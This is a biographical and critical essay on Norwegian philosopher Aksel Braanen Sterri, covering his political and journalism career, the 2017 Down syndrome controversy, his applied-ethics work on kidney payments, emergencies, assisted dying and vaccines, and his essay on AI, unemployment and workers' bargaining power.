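# Aksel Braanen Sterri: the career of a Norwegian philosopher, columnist and policy writer

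## Student politics, the Labour Party and the newspapers

Aksel Braanen Sterri is a Norwegian philosopher who came to AI policy through student politics, the Labour Party and newspaper commentary. Readers who follow AI policy are most likely to know Sterri through Langsikt (Senter for langsiktig politikk, or Centre for Long-Term Policy), a non-profit Norwegian think tank that started in 2023. Sterri is its fagsjef, roughly its head of research and policy. Much of Sterri's later writing is about existential risk from AI, the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Sterri previously spent several years in applied ethics, which is moral philosophy applied to practical questions such as organ donation, vaccination or assisted dying.

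Sterri earned a bachelor's degree in political science, with a minor in economics, from the University of Oslo in 2009, and a master's in political science there in 2012. According to Sterri's CV of September 2022, the master's thesis was about the welfare state and happiness. Sterri began a doctorate in philosophy in 2017. By then they had led a student parliament and worked for a political party, an encyclopaedia and a newspaper.

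### Student politics and the Labour Party

The first post was close to home. In 2008–09, the last year of the bachelor's degree, Sterri headed the student union at the social science faculty. In 2010–11 they led Studentparlamentet, the elected assembly of students at the University of Oslo, a full-time job that meant representing 28,000 people. (This is probably part of the reason why the master's degree took three years.)

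Studentparlamentet (2010) describes its executive committee as a body of five. According to the minutes of Studentparlamentet for 19 May 2010, the representatives elected Sterri and two other students to three of those seats, then elected Sterri leader, both times by acclamation. That November, in *Orientering fra leder*, Sterri told the representatives about coffee meetings with the heads of the subject committees, a talk on student democracy at the social science faculty, and a meeting arranged with the dean to get student representatives more control over money for student activities. In 2011–12 Sterri went on to head the culture board of Velferdstinget, the student welfare assembly in Oslo, which distributed 3.5 million kroner a year to student societies.

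From 2012 to 2013 Sterri was a trainee and analyst in the Labour Party, Norway's main social democratic party, which then led the government. In the same period they headed a think tank called Progressiv, which they list as a leadership position rather than work experience. Labour lost the September 2013 election. From 2013 to 2015 Sterri was a political adviser and editor at Store norske leksikon, a Norwegian online encyclopaedia with signed articles by specialists.

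Sterri remained interested in the party after leaving its staff. In 2014 the Oslo publisher Kagge published Sterri's *Tilbake til politikken* (Back to Politics), whose subtitle translates as "how Labour shall again become the people's party". The book was for general readers, and Sterri lists it as a non-academic publication. The Oxford Uehiro Centre, a practical ethics centre where Sterri later worked, says one of Sterri's four books is about social democracy and another is about power.

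Sterri was already trying to influence people's ideas for a living when Kagge published Knut Olav Åmås's *Makteliten* (The Elite), a book on power, in 2016. He contributed two chapters, 47 pages in all. His English title for the first, "Makten som knebler seg selv", is "Limited Power", though the Norwegian means something like "the power that gags itself". The second, "Ideenes makt over sinnene", is about the power of ideas over minds.

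### Dagbladet

From 2015 to 2017, Sterri was a full-time columnist and editorial writer at Dagbladet, an Oslo tabloid that both Sterri and the Oxford Uehiro Centre call Norway's second-biggest newspaper. Sterri wrote signed commentary and the unsigned leaders that give the newspaper's own view. In 2016 they also edited the opinion page, choosing and editing other people's submissions. They wrote a monthly column for the newspaper from 2017 to 2021, while working on their doctorate for most of that time.

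Two of the Dagbladet columns are about abortion. The first, from April 2016, discusses where the legal limit should be, and the second, from September 2018, discusses whether the law should allow abortion once the child could survive outside the womb. Sterri explains the view behind both in *Provokativ offentlig filosofi* (2018), an academic article on provocative public philosophy. Sterri holds that abortion before week 20 does the fetus no morally relevant harm because the capacity for consciousness has not yet developed. This criterion has uncomfortable consequences later in pregnancy and perhaps after birth. Sterri cites the two columns when arguing that a philosopher whose defence of abortion also implies a defence of infanticide should be honest about it.

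Sterri's documented newspaper posts were at Dagbladet. Some descriptions call them a columnist at Aftenposten, another Oslo daily, but the 2022 CV lists no post there. In the controversy that came next, Bjørn Hofmann and Ketil Slagstad used Aftenposten's debate pages in May 2017 to criticise Sterri for ignoring the cost of offering a fetal blood test to all pregnant women.

### The Down syndrome debate

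In April 2017 the magazine Minerva published an interview in which Sterri discussed whether there are ethical limits on which fetuses women may abort. Sterri said that people with Down syndrome could never live full lives, however much society did to accommodate them. Sterri had started as a doctoral fellow in philosophy at Oslo the day before.

The reaction lasted for months. Two critics asked whether Sterri would have killed thousands of disabled people as a doctor at Sonnenstein, a site of the Nazi euthanasia programme. A state secretary from the Progress Party thought universities should not offer doctoral posts to people with such attitudes. Several professors asked the rector to distance the university from the values behind the statement, but the rector refused. The Norwegian association for people with intellectual disabilities (NFU) reported Sterri to the police for hate speech.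 Hofmann and Carson, in *Filosofiens rolle i det offentlige ordskifte*, count the affair among the most prominent in a year when philosophers repeatedly made headlines in Norway.

Sterri writes that the statement would very likely have drawn less attention if they had still been a commentator at Dagbladet, since much of the criticism was explicitly about the university. They take this as a good sign, because it means people still trust academics, but also as a reason for academics to be careful with that trust.

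Sterri had made the full argument behind the statement before the interview, in an October 2014 essay for the weekly Morgenbladet, written while they were still at the encyclopaedia. The essay defends "sorteringssamfunnet", the "sorting society", a term that opponents of selective abortion use as a reproach. Sterri argues that parents should have wide freedom in choices with large consequences for their family, and that a child with Down syndrome is an extra burden on parents and siblings. Overriding the parents' choice therefore requires a weighty reason. In reply to the objection that people with Down syndrome might disappear, Sterri argues that if a vaccine could ensure that nobody was born with the condition, we would use it. Sterri adds that if the number of births stays the same, it is better that the children who are born are those with the best prospects of a good life.

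The medical ethicist Morten Magelssen accepted the point about the vaccine but rejected the conclusion, because a vaccine prevents a life from starting whereas abortion ends one. He also objected to the clause in the abortion law of the time that allowed abortion after week 12 for serious illness in the fetus. In his view, the clause graded the right to life by the fetus's characteristics, and the large number of selective abortions signaled to people with Down syndrome that they are worth less. Sterri replied that one could read the clause as sparing women a further ordeal before the abortion board, and that an earlier blood test or a later limit for abortion on request could make it unnecessary. Sterri agreed that abortion sends a stronger signal than a vaccine would, but held that the harm was still too small to justify restricting women's choices, and admitted to having only intuitions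 to appeal to. The disagreement does seem to rest on intuitions, and the vaccine comparison supports Sterri's conclusion less than it first appears to, because it doesn't answer Magelssen's distinction.

Sterri still defends the argument but admits three mistakes in how they presented it. The worst was the word "fullverdig". Sterri meant it to describe how well a life goes for the person living it, but it literally suggests full worth and closely resembles the Norwegian word for human dignity. Many people heard a claim about moral status, which Sterri concedes was understandable. The second mistake was that they said too little about what makes a life good. They relied on what they took to be shared intuitions and on a short list of capacities (rationality, control over one's own life, the ability to seek truth) that the philosopher Espen Gamlund found needlessly intellectual. Third, readers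 of the interview could not see why quality of life mattered to abortion. Sterri concludes that every text has to make sense without the others, and that an interview is a poor format for a long chain of reasoning.

### What a philosopher should do in public

In most of the 2018 article, Sterri draws a more general distinction between two ways of doing philosophy in public. A cautious philosopher shows that an issue has several sides and tends to leave the conclusion to the reader. A provocative philosopher, such as Peter Singer, who has defended infanticide in some cases, takes up contentious subjects, challenges the consensus and follows the argument to an explicit conclusion about what we should do, even an unpleasant one. Sterri says the provocative philosopher foresees and accepts that people will be offended, but doesn't aim to offend them. The two are ideal types and most real contributions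 fall somewhere between them, but Sterri firmly favours the provocative approach.

Sterri grants that provocation creates noise, but suggests that a debate which is 80 percent noise can still leave people with more insight than a quiet one if enough of them follow it. They also expect provocative philosophers to make room for cautious ones by raising the demand for philosophy. Sterri's experience as an opinion editor makes their claims about what editors ask for and readers read believable. But the 80 percent is an illustration, and Sterri has little evidence that the insight outweighs the noise, apart from some good contributions that the 2017 debate prompted.

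Critics also worry that philosophers who draw practical conclusions stray outside their competence and erode public trust. Sterri answers that somebody has to combine the findings of different disciplines and say what they imply, and that if philosophers decline, others will do it. Economists already rank lives and recommend policies with few qualms. Weighing the arguments is often the hardest part, so an academic who stops short of it withholds the help citizens most need. Caution can also be less than honest, since a philosopher who privately opposes selective abortion may present only the considerations against it and leave readers to infer a conclusion that nobody has defended.

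I find this the better half of the defence —

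## Doctoral and postdoctoral work in applied ethics

Sterri had started the doctorate the day before the Minerva interview and finished it four years later, in 2021, at the University of Oslo. The Oxford Uehiro Centre describes the thesis, "The ethics of delicate deals", as a study of our duties to people who take part in delicate market transactions, which are roughly trades that make many people morally uneasy even when both sides agree to them. Much of what Sterri published in these years also deals with morally uncomfortable subjects. Sterri lists a chapter on computer-generated child pornography, written with the philosopher Ole Martin Moen, an article on sex selection in India and a chapter on sex robots, as well as a less controversial article on basic income.

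Sterri spent part of the doctorate abroad, with stays at the Oxford Uehiro Centre in 2017 and 2019 and a year at Harvard's Department of Government in 2019–20 on a Fulbright grant.

### Paying for kidneys

Sterri published two articles in 2021 on a kidney market that the philosophers Charles Erin and John Harris proposed in 1994. Under their scheme, the government is the only buyer of kidneys, pays every donor the same price and gives the kidneys to patients for free according to need, so a rich patient can't outbid a poor one. In "Why States Should Buy Kidneys", Sterri argues that states have a duty to set up such a scheme.

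Sterri summarises the argument in *We have a duty to pay for kidneys*. When someone's kidneys fail, we don't normally expect their relatives to pay for dialysis. We treat it as a collective responsibility, and US taxpayers spend $34 billion on it. But dialysis is a worse treatment than a transplant. Sterri cites a five-year survival rate of 35 percent on dialysis and 80 percent after a transplant, though the gap probably overstates the benefit to any given patient, since doctors select healthier patients for surgery. If the collective owes the sick the best treatment available at reasonable cost, it owes them kidneys, provided it can get them without placing excessive burdens on anyone. Sterri thinks it can do this by paying donors. At present, patients have to find a living donor and may not offer them money, so the burden falls on family and friends. About 100,000 people are on the US waiting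 list.

Cécile Fabre, a political philosopher, agrees that we have duties to donate kidneys, but she thinks it is wrong to pay people for doing their duty. If you come across someone drowning in a shallow pond, for example, you have to save them, and it would be wrong to ask for money first. Sterri accepts the point about the pond, but notes that a town may pay a lifeguard to watch the swimming pool. You owe the rescue at the pond directly to the person in the water, whereas the community owes the swimmers safety, hires a lifeguard to provide it, and then owes the lifeguard decent pay. Sterri thinks kidney donors are like the lifeguard, and concludes that justice requires the community to pay them.

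This is a good reply if the duty to kidney patients belongs to the community. Someone who thinks each of us owes a kidney directly to a patient will reject that premise, and the comparison with a lifeguard can't settle the disagreement. Donors also lose a kidney, while lifeguards don't have to give up an organ, so the argument depends heavily on Sterri's condition that nobody should bear an excessive burden.

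The second article, *Prize, Not Price* (2020, in print 2021), considers what a payment to donors would communicate. It proposes keeping the money and adding a ceremony, where the minister of health thanks the donors on behalf of everyone and each donor gets a diploma, a standing ovation and $100,000. Sterri wants people to see the payment as a reward, which publicly recognises that someone has done something extraordinary, rather than as an incentive to donate or compensation for any loss.

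Sterri uses the ceremony to answer worries about paying donors. Michael Sandel suggests that payment may be the wrong way to value a donated kidney, much as it can be insulting to pay a friend who helps you move house. Sterri replies that the Nobel Prize comes with $1 million, which nobody takes to be the value of the discovery. Another worry is that selling a kidney would become a mark of poverty. In Iran, the only country with a single-buyer scheme, many donors say they find it demeaning. Sterri expects a large sum and public honour to attract people from all backgrounds, and cites a survey in Philadelphia in which 31.3 percent of people with household incomes above $100,000 said they would sell a kidney for $100,000. But the share was 47.9 percent among those with incomes below $20,000, so poorer people would probably still be overrepresented. It is also much easier to say yes in a survey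 than to go into surgery.

The third worry comes from Richard Titmuss, who argued against a market in blood. If we buy what people used to give, we may teach everyone that we only help others for money. Sterri replies that living donors today mostly give to relatives and friends, so the current system mainly shows loyalty to one's own. Under the reward scheme, strangers would make a sacrifice for fellow citizens and the community would thank them for it. Sterri admits that whether the public would see it that way is an empirical question, and suggests survey experiments that vary the sum and the description.

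Sterri argues that kidney donors should receive money, not just a medal. He cites an estimate that each donated kidney saves $1.3 million in health care costs, and thinks donors should get a fair share of that. He also expects a generous sum to attract more donors, and argues that it relieves the recipient of a debt of gratitude they could never repay.

Simon Rippon's objection is harder to answer, and Sterri calls it forceful. Rippon holds that everyone has a right to veto physical intrusions into the most intimate parts of their body, and that offering to buy a kidney from someone too poor to refuse violates this right. In *Organ Markets and Disrespectful Demands*, Rippon (2017) was arguing against libertarians, who rely on strong property rights, but the objection also applies to Sterri, who doesn't. If the only person who can save you from drowning has no duty to do so and will only do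 it in return for one of your kidneys, you may be better off with the offer than without it, but the demand is still disrespectful.

Sterri considers barring people without decent options from donating, but points out that this would take away an option some of them may want. The benefit to the donor can also outweigh the disrespect. Sterri then changes the example. A storm is coming, and none of the hundreds of people in a village dares to go out. They know a mother whose son needs a kidney, so they ask the drowning person whether she would give him one if the mother risks her own life to rescue her. The offer doesn't seem wrong, although the drowning person has no more choice than before. Sterri concludes that respect depends on other things, such as whether the reward is proportional to the sacrifice, and that a state buying kidneys for dying patients resembles the villagers more than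 the lone rescuer.

The village example shows that an offer can be acceptable even when the person has no decent alternative. But the villagers have no other way to help the drowning woman, whereas a state that can pay $100,000 for a poor person's kidney could also spend money on making that person less poor.

### What makes an emergency different

In the reply to Fabre, Sterri grants that we have unconditional duties to help in emergencies but denies that this extends easily to other situations. Sterri and Moen explain why in *The ethics of emergencies* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2020), which examines whether our duties are stronger in emergencies than elsewhere. In 2021 the article won Sterri the $4,000 Norwegian Fulbright prize for best article by a young researcher.

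Suppose you walk past a shallow pond where a child is drowning, and saving her will ruin your clothes, phone and laptop, which cost $3,000 to replace. Clearly you have to save her. Now suppose that the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity, can save one life for every extra $3,000 it receives. Most people think donating would be good but not required. Peter Singer and Peter Unger say that the cases are morally alike and that we should give away far more than we do. Others, such as Jeremy Waldron and Larry Temkin, think emergencies are special, but they then have to explain why. Waldron appeals to proximity, which Sterri and Moen doubt is the answer, because you could still have the duty if you saw an accident through a camera a thousand miles away and could help at the same cost.

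Their own answer is that emergency norms are an informal insurance scheme. Insurance suits losses that are large, rare and hard to foresee, such as the theft of a car. It doesn't suit car washes, because everyone needs them regularly and insured people would take less care to keep their cars clean. A written contract is impractical for some sudden needs. If you choke in a restaurant, you need help from whoever is there. So each of us has to be willing to drop what we are doing and help, and this willingness is the premium for being able to count on others. A person who walks past the pond is free-riding on a scheme that protects them too, which could explain why we condemn them more harshly than someone who doesn't donate.

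Malaria kills, as drowning does, but the need for bednets is predictable, and anyone with money can meet it from anywhere. Someone who receives a bednet is also still poor. If we had to rush to help every time we learned of such a need, we would live in a constant emergency and have trouble functioning as parents, friends or workers. Sterri and Moen think institutions usually handle constant needs better than individuals do.

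They test the model on some awkward cases:

- You are on your way to sell an uninsured Rolex and use the money to save three children from malaria, when you see a child drowning and have no time to take off the watch. You should jump in. Many people can donate but few can reach the pond, and the norm would collapse if people could excuse themselves by pointing to a planned donation.
- A chief executive with a broken leg asks you to drive to an important business meeting before the hospital. You can refuse, because the scheme only covers getting people out of harm's way.
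- You can save a child from a runaway trolley only by diverting it into your uninsured Bugatti, which holds your life savings. Sterri and Moen are less certain here. They lean towards having no upper limit on material losses, since rescuers shouldn't have to do sums, and they want the community to reimburse the owner afterwards. They treat the loss of a limb differently because nobody can reimburse it.

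Sterri and Moen argue that even people who judge each act by its consequences, as Singer and Unger do, have reason to follow the norms, because we rarely know all the consequences and tend to judge them in our own favour. They allow exceptions, and think it would arguably be right to let one child drown if that would save a thousand people elsewhere. Even then, others might be wise to blame the person who did it.

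This matters because philosophers have used the pond to argue that we owe just as much to the distant poor. If our duty at the pond is partly an insurance premium, that argument is much weaker. Sterri and Moen leave open that we may have to donate a substantial part of our income for other reasons. An uncomfortable feature of the model is that it works best when everyone runs about the same risk. People whose need is constant get little from it and depend on institutions that may not exist. Kidney failure is a constant need, at least for a society as a whole, and Sterri has described the institution he thinks should meet it.

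### Assisted dying

By then Sterri and Moen had also co-written a short book, *Aktiv dødshjelp: Etikk ved livets slutt* (Assisted Dying: Ethics at the End of Life), published in 2019. Norwegian law allowed patients to refuse life-prolonging treatment but banned both assisted suicide, where the patient takes the final step, and euthanasia, where somebody else does. Sindre Brennhagen, who reviewed the book in Filosofisk supplement (2019), a student-run philosophy journal in Oslo, wrote that every party in parliament except the Progress Party opposed any change.

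Sterri and Moen argue for legalising assisted dying for some people, rejecting both a total ban and assistance for anyone who wants it. Death is irreversible, but it reliably ends pain, so they think it can be the least bad option for someone whose life is very bad and who has no hope of recovery. Where it is hard to say whether ending a life is right or wrong, they would give great weight to the person's own choice.

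Sterri and Moen make this case in 14 pages and spend about 80 on objections, such as medical ethics and pressure on vulnerable groups. Doctors, for example, would have the right to refuse to take part. Brennhagen is sceptical of consequentialist ethics but reports nodding along irritatingly often. Brennhagen's main reservation is that so short a book may treat opponents too lightly. *Om verdighet og valgfrihet* (2020), a review in the Norwegian psychologists' journal, is also sympathetic, although its author was still in doubt after reading the book. Sterri and Moen use such doubt as an argument for leaving the choice to the people concerned. An opponent could reply that doubt about something irreversible is a reason to hold back. The book won the Christian Sandsdalen prize in 2020.

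Lars Johan Materstvedt criticised Sterri and Moen's view of assisted dying at length in a 2022 book, and they replied in *Dødshjelp og tvangsfilosofi* (roughly "Assisted dying and the philosophy of coercion", 2023). Morten Magelssen, Sterri's opponent in the exchange about selective abortion, published a critical reading in the Nordic applied ethics journal *Etikk i praksis* in 2025. Sterri and Moen answered in *Dødshjelp bør legaliseres i Norge* (2025) that Norway should legalise assisted dying for people who suffer unbearably, have no prospect of improvement, and have made a competent, consistent and unpressured choice to die.

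A critic in Sykepleien, the Norwegian nurses' journal, objects that such criteria open the way to unfair differences in treatment. This is a real difficulty, because if self-determination justifies assisted dying, it is hard to see why a competent person who suffers somewhat less should be turned away. Sterri and Moen hold that the authorities should only offer help to people who actually have an interest in dying. This limit is principled, but it requires somebody to judge from the outside whose life is bad enough, and they defended self-determination partly because this is hard to judge.

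Dementia makes the problem worse because a patient may lose the ability to make a competent choice before the suffering becomes unbearable. In *Demens og dødshjelp*, Koksvik (2026) notes that the subject is almost absent from the ongoing Norwegian debate, although assisted dying for people with dementia already takes place in the Netherlands.

### Contagion and vaccines

After the doctorate, Sterri became a postdoctoral researcher at the Faculty of Health Sciences at OsloMet, a university in Oslo. As part of the post, Sterri led a three-year project from 2021, "Ethics of Contagion: How We Should Respond to the Spread of Infectious Diseases". The Research Council of Norway funded it with about $450,000. Sterri spent 2021–22 at the Oxford Uehiro Centre, with a junior research fellowship at Linacre College, and returned to Harvard's Department of Government for 2022–23.

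The Oxford Uehiro Centre says the project builds on the thesis. Sterri's paper on vaccines makes the connection between infection and organ sales clear. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several countries stopped using vaccines that had rare but severe side effects. In May 2021, an expert committee in Norway recommended excluding the AstraZeneca and Janssen vaccines from the vaccination programme, as the Ministry of Health and Care Services reported in *Mr Bent Høie has received the expert committee's vaccination report* (2021). In *Vaccination, Risk, and Beneficence* (2025), Sterri asks whether health authorities should exclude such vaccines even if the resulting delay is likely to do more harm than the side effects.

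Sterri thinks the best case for excluding riskier vaccines rests on a Principle of Sufficient Benefit, which says that authorities should only offer a vaccine if it improves the recipient's own prospects enough. A healthy 25-year-old, for example, is unlikely to become seriously ill, so a vaccine with a small risk of a dangerous blood clot may do little for them, even if it helps to protect everyone else. Sterri objects that the principle is self-defeating, leads to unfair and worse results for society, and prevents people from doing their duty. Sterri thinks these objections defeat the case for exclusion. But Sterri still sees something right in putting the recipient first, and so proposes compensating people who take the riskier vaccine. The 25-year-old would then get something in return for a risk that mainly benefits others, much as kidney donors would under Sterri's proposal for them.

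PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, also lists a 2026 article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* on a global redistributive auction for vaccines. Sterri wrote it with Peder Skjelbred, who has also co-written work on AI with him.

The OsloMet post was due to end in 2024. The byline of the 2025 article on assisted dying gives Sterri's affiliations as Langsikt and the University of Oslo, and PhilPeople lists Sterri as a researcher at the university's philosophy department. These are good evidence of a continuing connection to the university, but since neither is a university staff page, they don't prove that it employs Sterri.

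### Habits of argument

Sterri tends to grant opponents a lot and then argue that their conclusion still doesn't follow. In the article on sex selection in India, whose abstract is on PhilArchive, Sterri considers a situation where the practice severely harms third parties and perpetuates discrimination, sets aside the usual reply that women have a right to procreative autonomy, and still argues that a common case for a ban fails. In *Prize, Not Price*, Sterri tells readers unmoved by the three worries to design around them anyway, because many other people find them forceful.

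Sterri treats thought experiments similarly, rarely dismissing an opponent's example but changing one feature of it to see whether the intuition still holds. The pond becomes a swimming pool with a lifeguard, and Rippon's lone rescuer becomes a village. This is a good way to find out which feature matters, although a new example can introduce other differences, as the village does.

Sterri also tends to look for arrangements that reduce the conflict. Sterri writes that the interesting question in the ethics of markets is "whether any good ways exist" of doing something. The kidney donor, the owner of the Bugatti and the person who takes the riskier vaccine all bear a burden for the benefit of others, and in each case Sterri wants the community to compensate them. This makes the proposals more attractive than the markets people usually object to, but also more dependent on a competent and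 generous state. If a government adopted the payment for kidneys but cut the sum and dropped the ceremony, Sterri's defence would not cover the result.

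## Teaching technology ethics and the first essay on AI and work

The earliest work on AI listed in Sterri's CV is a teaching fellowship in Tech Ethics at Harvard in autumn 2019, during the Fulbright year. The stem cell scientist Douglas Melton taught the course with Michael Sandel, whose worry about paying for kidneys Sterri soon answered in print. Melton and Sandel had taught versions of it for about ten years, first as "Ethics and Biotechnology". Takahashi reports in *A Brave New World* that they later added AI, robots, algorithms and big data, and that more than 1,000 students came on the first day in 2019. Harvard gave Sterri a certificate of distinction for teaching the course.

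### Ethics for students who work with data

Sterri co-led a University of Oslo course on data analysis and machine learning for honours students in 2021 and 2022, and was still teaching on it in 2024. According to the university's *HON2200* page, students learn statistics, data processing in Python and digital ethics before doing a project in groups of students from different fields. Gramstad, a particle physicist who analyses data from the Large Hadron Collider, taught statistics in January 2024, and Sterri took over in February to teach the ethics of algorithms (Gramstad, 2024, *HON2200*).

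Sterri also lists "Embedded EthiCS" among their work at the university. The name comes from a programme described on the Berkman Klein Center's page *Embedded EthiCS* (2018). Philosophers in the programme join computer science courses and teach a module on an ethical issue that the course material raises. A 2025 course page, *Forberedelser*, lists two articles on data ownership and the economics of data for students to read before a session on digital ethics with Sterri.

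Sterri's *Algoritmisk rettferdighet* (2023), the slides for a February lecture, starts with COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit new crimes. The news organisation ProPublica accused the program of bias because it wrongly labelled black people as high-risk more often than white people. COMPAS's developer replied that its predictions were equally accurate for both groups. Each side relied on a different statistical definition of fairness. There are at least 11 such definitions, and an algorithm usually can't satisfy all of them at once.

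Sterri then gave the students a simpler case. People in two rooms each get a weighted coin with its chance of landing heads printed on it. The algorithm predicts heads if the number is above 0.5, regardless of which room the person is in.

| Room | Chance of heads | People | Prediction | Land heads | Land tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 12 | Heads | 9 | 3 |
| A | 0.125 | 8 | Tails | 1 | 7 |
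| B | 0.6 | 10 | Heads | 6 | 4 |
| B | 0.4 | 10 | Tails | 4 | 6 |

Of the ten people in each room who get tails, the algorithm wrongly predicts heads for three in room A and four in room B, so it is unfair to room B by ProPublica's standard. But it gives everyone the correct odds. It makes more mistakes in room B only because the coins there are closer to 50/50. Sterri concludes that most of the statistical definitions wrongly classify the algorithm as unfair.

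Sterri left the students to discuss whether this clears COMPAS. It probably doesn't, because discrimination may have shaped a person's past but plays no part in how the coins are weighted. The lecture's next example, university admissions, raises this problem. If a university trains an algorithm on former students, and some of them did badly because of discrimination, the algorithm may learn to reject applicants like them. Someone also has to decide what counts as success. Sterri points out that applicants today know the criteria but not the goal, while with machine learning they would know the goal but not the criteria.

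Sterri took a similar approach to the environment in a September 2023 talk at the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. In *Bærekraftig maskinlæring*, Sterri (2023) objected to the principle that machine learning is only acceptable if it is climate neutral overall, since a cure for cancer would be worth some emissions. Officials could instead rank projects by their benefit to society, but they would struggle to judge this and would slow everything down. Sterri settled on a carbon tax, which leaves most of that ranking to prices, but also wanted green subsidies because a market gives rich people more influence than poor people and ignores animal welfare.

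### Sex robots and markets in data

Sterri's handbook chapter with the philosopher Brian Earp is closer to his earlier work in applied ethics. In *The Ethics of Sex Robots*, Sterri and Earp (2021) ask what, if anything, is wrong with having sex with a robot. They assume that the robots are mere machines, which can't be harmed, and that people can reliably tell them from humans. Making or using one may still be wrong, for example because of how it affects people. Sterri and Earp defend regulation by harm reduction, which accepts that some people will use sex robots and tries to limit the damage. Assuming that the robots are mere machines makes the problem much easier, and the chapter's conclusion wouldn't carry over to robots that could suffer.

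By September 2022, Sterri was also planning a chapter called "Markets in Data" with the economist Glen Weyl, for a book edited by the philosopher David Edmonds. An early contents list at the bookseller Blackwell's names Sterri and Weyl as its authors. The chapter appeared in Edmonds's *AI Morality* (2024) as "What's Your Price? Three Cheers for Data Markets", with Sterri as sole author, according to the final contents list at Schweitzer Online, another bookseller.

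Sterri had discussed Weyl's ideas with the Oslo students in 2023. *Data-etikk* (Sterri, 2023) lists reasons to doubt that giving companies data in return for free services is an ordinary deal made by informed customers. Customers may not know what they are agreeing to, they can only take the offer or leave it, and they also give away information about other people. Weyl and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier want to treat data as labour. People would own their data, decide who may use it, be paid for it, and form unions to bargain with the companies. In return, they would pay for the services.

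One reason in the slides to be careful with this is that many people can use the same data at once without using it up, so society may lose a lot if whoever controls it keeps it to themselves. For homework, Sterri had the students write a newspaper op-ed of at most 3,500 characters.

### Why Sterri preferred the welfare state

Sterri was interested in bargaining power before they wrote about AI. In the article *Heller velferdsstat enn borgerlønn* ("Welfare State, Not Basic Income"; Sterri, 2020), Sterri considers whether Norway should pay every adult citizen enough to live on, regardless of need or work. Paying 4.2 million adults 221,300 kroner a year, the EU poverty line, would cost about 930 billion kroner, or two-thirds of all state spending. The net cost would be lower because some of the money would come back as tax and the payment could replace other benefits.

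Some object that a basic income lets people who could work live off those who do. Sterri imagines two people who move to northern Norway with the same resources. One farms from early morning, while the other, charmed by the midnight sun, becomes an artist without much talent. It seems unfair to make the farmer support the artist, unless discrimination or a lack of capital kept the artist from earning a living. Sterri concludes that people who face higher barriers have a stronger claim to support. This favours the welfare state, which can give ill or disabled people more than a flat payment to everyone could.

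Sterri mainly argues that a basic income might not last. If people worked less, tax revenue would fall and politicians would be tempted to cut the payment. Norway's child benefit, the scheme most like a basic income, lost much of its value because politicians didn't adjust it for inflation between 1996 and 2018. Support from the left and right is also weaker than it looks, because Milton Friedman wanted a basic income to replace the welfare state, whereas the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs wants it added on top. Sterri would rather reform the welfare state, with longer unemployment benefits and a nearly unconditional minimum income for people who now depend on social assistance.

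All this assumes that most people can find work. Sterri considered mass unemployment from automation highly speculative at the time, and limited the article to a Norway with unemployment below 10 percent. But Sterri granted that the welfare state would be poorly suited to a world without work, because it is designed to get people into jobs and ties many benefits to previous wages. In that world, a basic income would look attractive.

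### The transition paradox

Two years later, Sterri started from the scenario they had set aside. In April 2022, they published the essay *AI and the Transition Paradox* on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog. That same year, they gave a lecture called "AI, Work, and Power" to master's students at Oxford. The essay begins with what Sterri calls the prevailing story, in which AI becomes better and cheaper than humans at most tasks, creating enormous wealth but leaving little demand for most people's labour. Sterri says people can and should challenge this story, but accepts it here to ask how ordinary people could still live well.

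Sterri divides this into an easy question and a hard one. The easy question is what could replace work as a source of income and meaning. For income, Sterri discusses a proposal from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to tax companies and property and pay everyone a basic income. Meaning is less straightforward, because many people like their jobs and find it demeaning to receive welfare. Sterri, whose master's thesis was about happiness and the welfare state, replies that retired people report being happier than people who work, and that the young are also happier than people of prime working age. Sterri thinks the likelier explanation is that not working stops feeling like failure once nobody expects you to work, rather than that pensioners feel they have earned their rest. This may be right, but pensioners can look back on a career and most young people expect to have one, so their happiness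 is weak evidence about a life without any work.

Sterri thinks tech optimists implicitly agree with the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argues that countries spend more on education, health care and social insurance as they get richer, because people want these things and democracies respond. Sterri, who had worked for the Labour Party, finds it more plausible that ordinary people, often led by organised labour, had to fight for these institutions. In this account, workers could stop production by striking, elites feared revolution, especially after 1917, and full-employment policies gave workers more bargaining power.

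If that history is right, AI creates what Sterri calls the transition paradox: the more workers it replaces, the harder it becomes to build the institutions those workers will need. Suppose the workers at a large port want the government to tax the port's owners and support people who have lost their jobs. Today they can strike. Ships then queue outside, factories run out of parts, and the owners and the government have a reason to negotiate. If AI ran the cranes, the trucks and the paperwork, the former workers could still protest at the gate, but the ships would leave on time. The few people still repairing the cranes might be able to stop the port, but thousands of unemployed people would want their jobs, which would push down the repairers' wages and make striking risky.

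Meanwhile, the government has less money because it relies on taxes on wages and consumption. It could tax capital and property, as Altman suggests, but Sterri notes that governments did little of this even when social democracy and unions were at their strongest. They already struggle to tax the companies that lead AI development, and Sterri sees no reason to expect more success when those companies are bigger and everyone depends on them. Without political pressure, governments are more likely to respond to falling revenue by cutting spending.

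Sterri doesn't discuss Norway's heavy taxes on oil companies, which are a partial counterexample. An AI company can move more easily than an oil company, which has to operate where the oil is.

### Could the unemployed vote for a basic income?

The most serious problem for the argument is that people who lose their jobs can still vote. If AI replaced most workers, the unemployed would be a majority and could elect a government that promised them a basic income. Sterri has two answers to this.

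One is that the unemployed may not unite behind that demand, but instead lose faith in the political system or blame immigrants or foreign powers. The other is that democracy may not survive once votes are the only power ordinary people have. In Sterri's view, people won political rights because the country needed them to produce its wealth and defend it against invasion. If AI can do both, it is unclear how people would resist someone who tried to take those rights away.

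The first answer shows only that voters might fail. Pensioners can't strike either, yet politicians still work hard to keep them happy, although pensioners live in a society that depends on other people's work. The second answer is stronger because it applies even if voters know exactly what they want, but it describes the end of the process. If AI replaces workers over many years, there will be a period when many people have lost their jobs but many others can still strike and votes still count. The argument is therefore a good reason to act early, but it doesn't show that reform is impossible.

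Sterri also writes that solving the paradox can't be an afterthought, and that AI should be developed by and for workers, so that it makes them more productive and gives them more control over the means of production. This is the least convincing part of the essay. A company that can save money by replacing its workers has little reason to develop AI that empowers them, and Sterri doesn't explain who would make it do so. Forcing companies to do this would take political power, which Sterri expects workers to lose.

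The 2020 article helps explain why Sterri isn't satisfied with Altman's proposal. In both texts, Sterri sees the appeal of a basic income but doubts that governments would keep paying a generous one. In 2020, the danger was that the middle class would stop supporting it because they got too little for their taxes. If hardly anyone had a job, far more people would want the payment, but they would have less power to defend it. The welfare state, which Sterri prefers, would be in trouble too, since it also depends on taxes from people who work.

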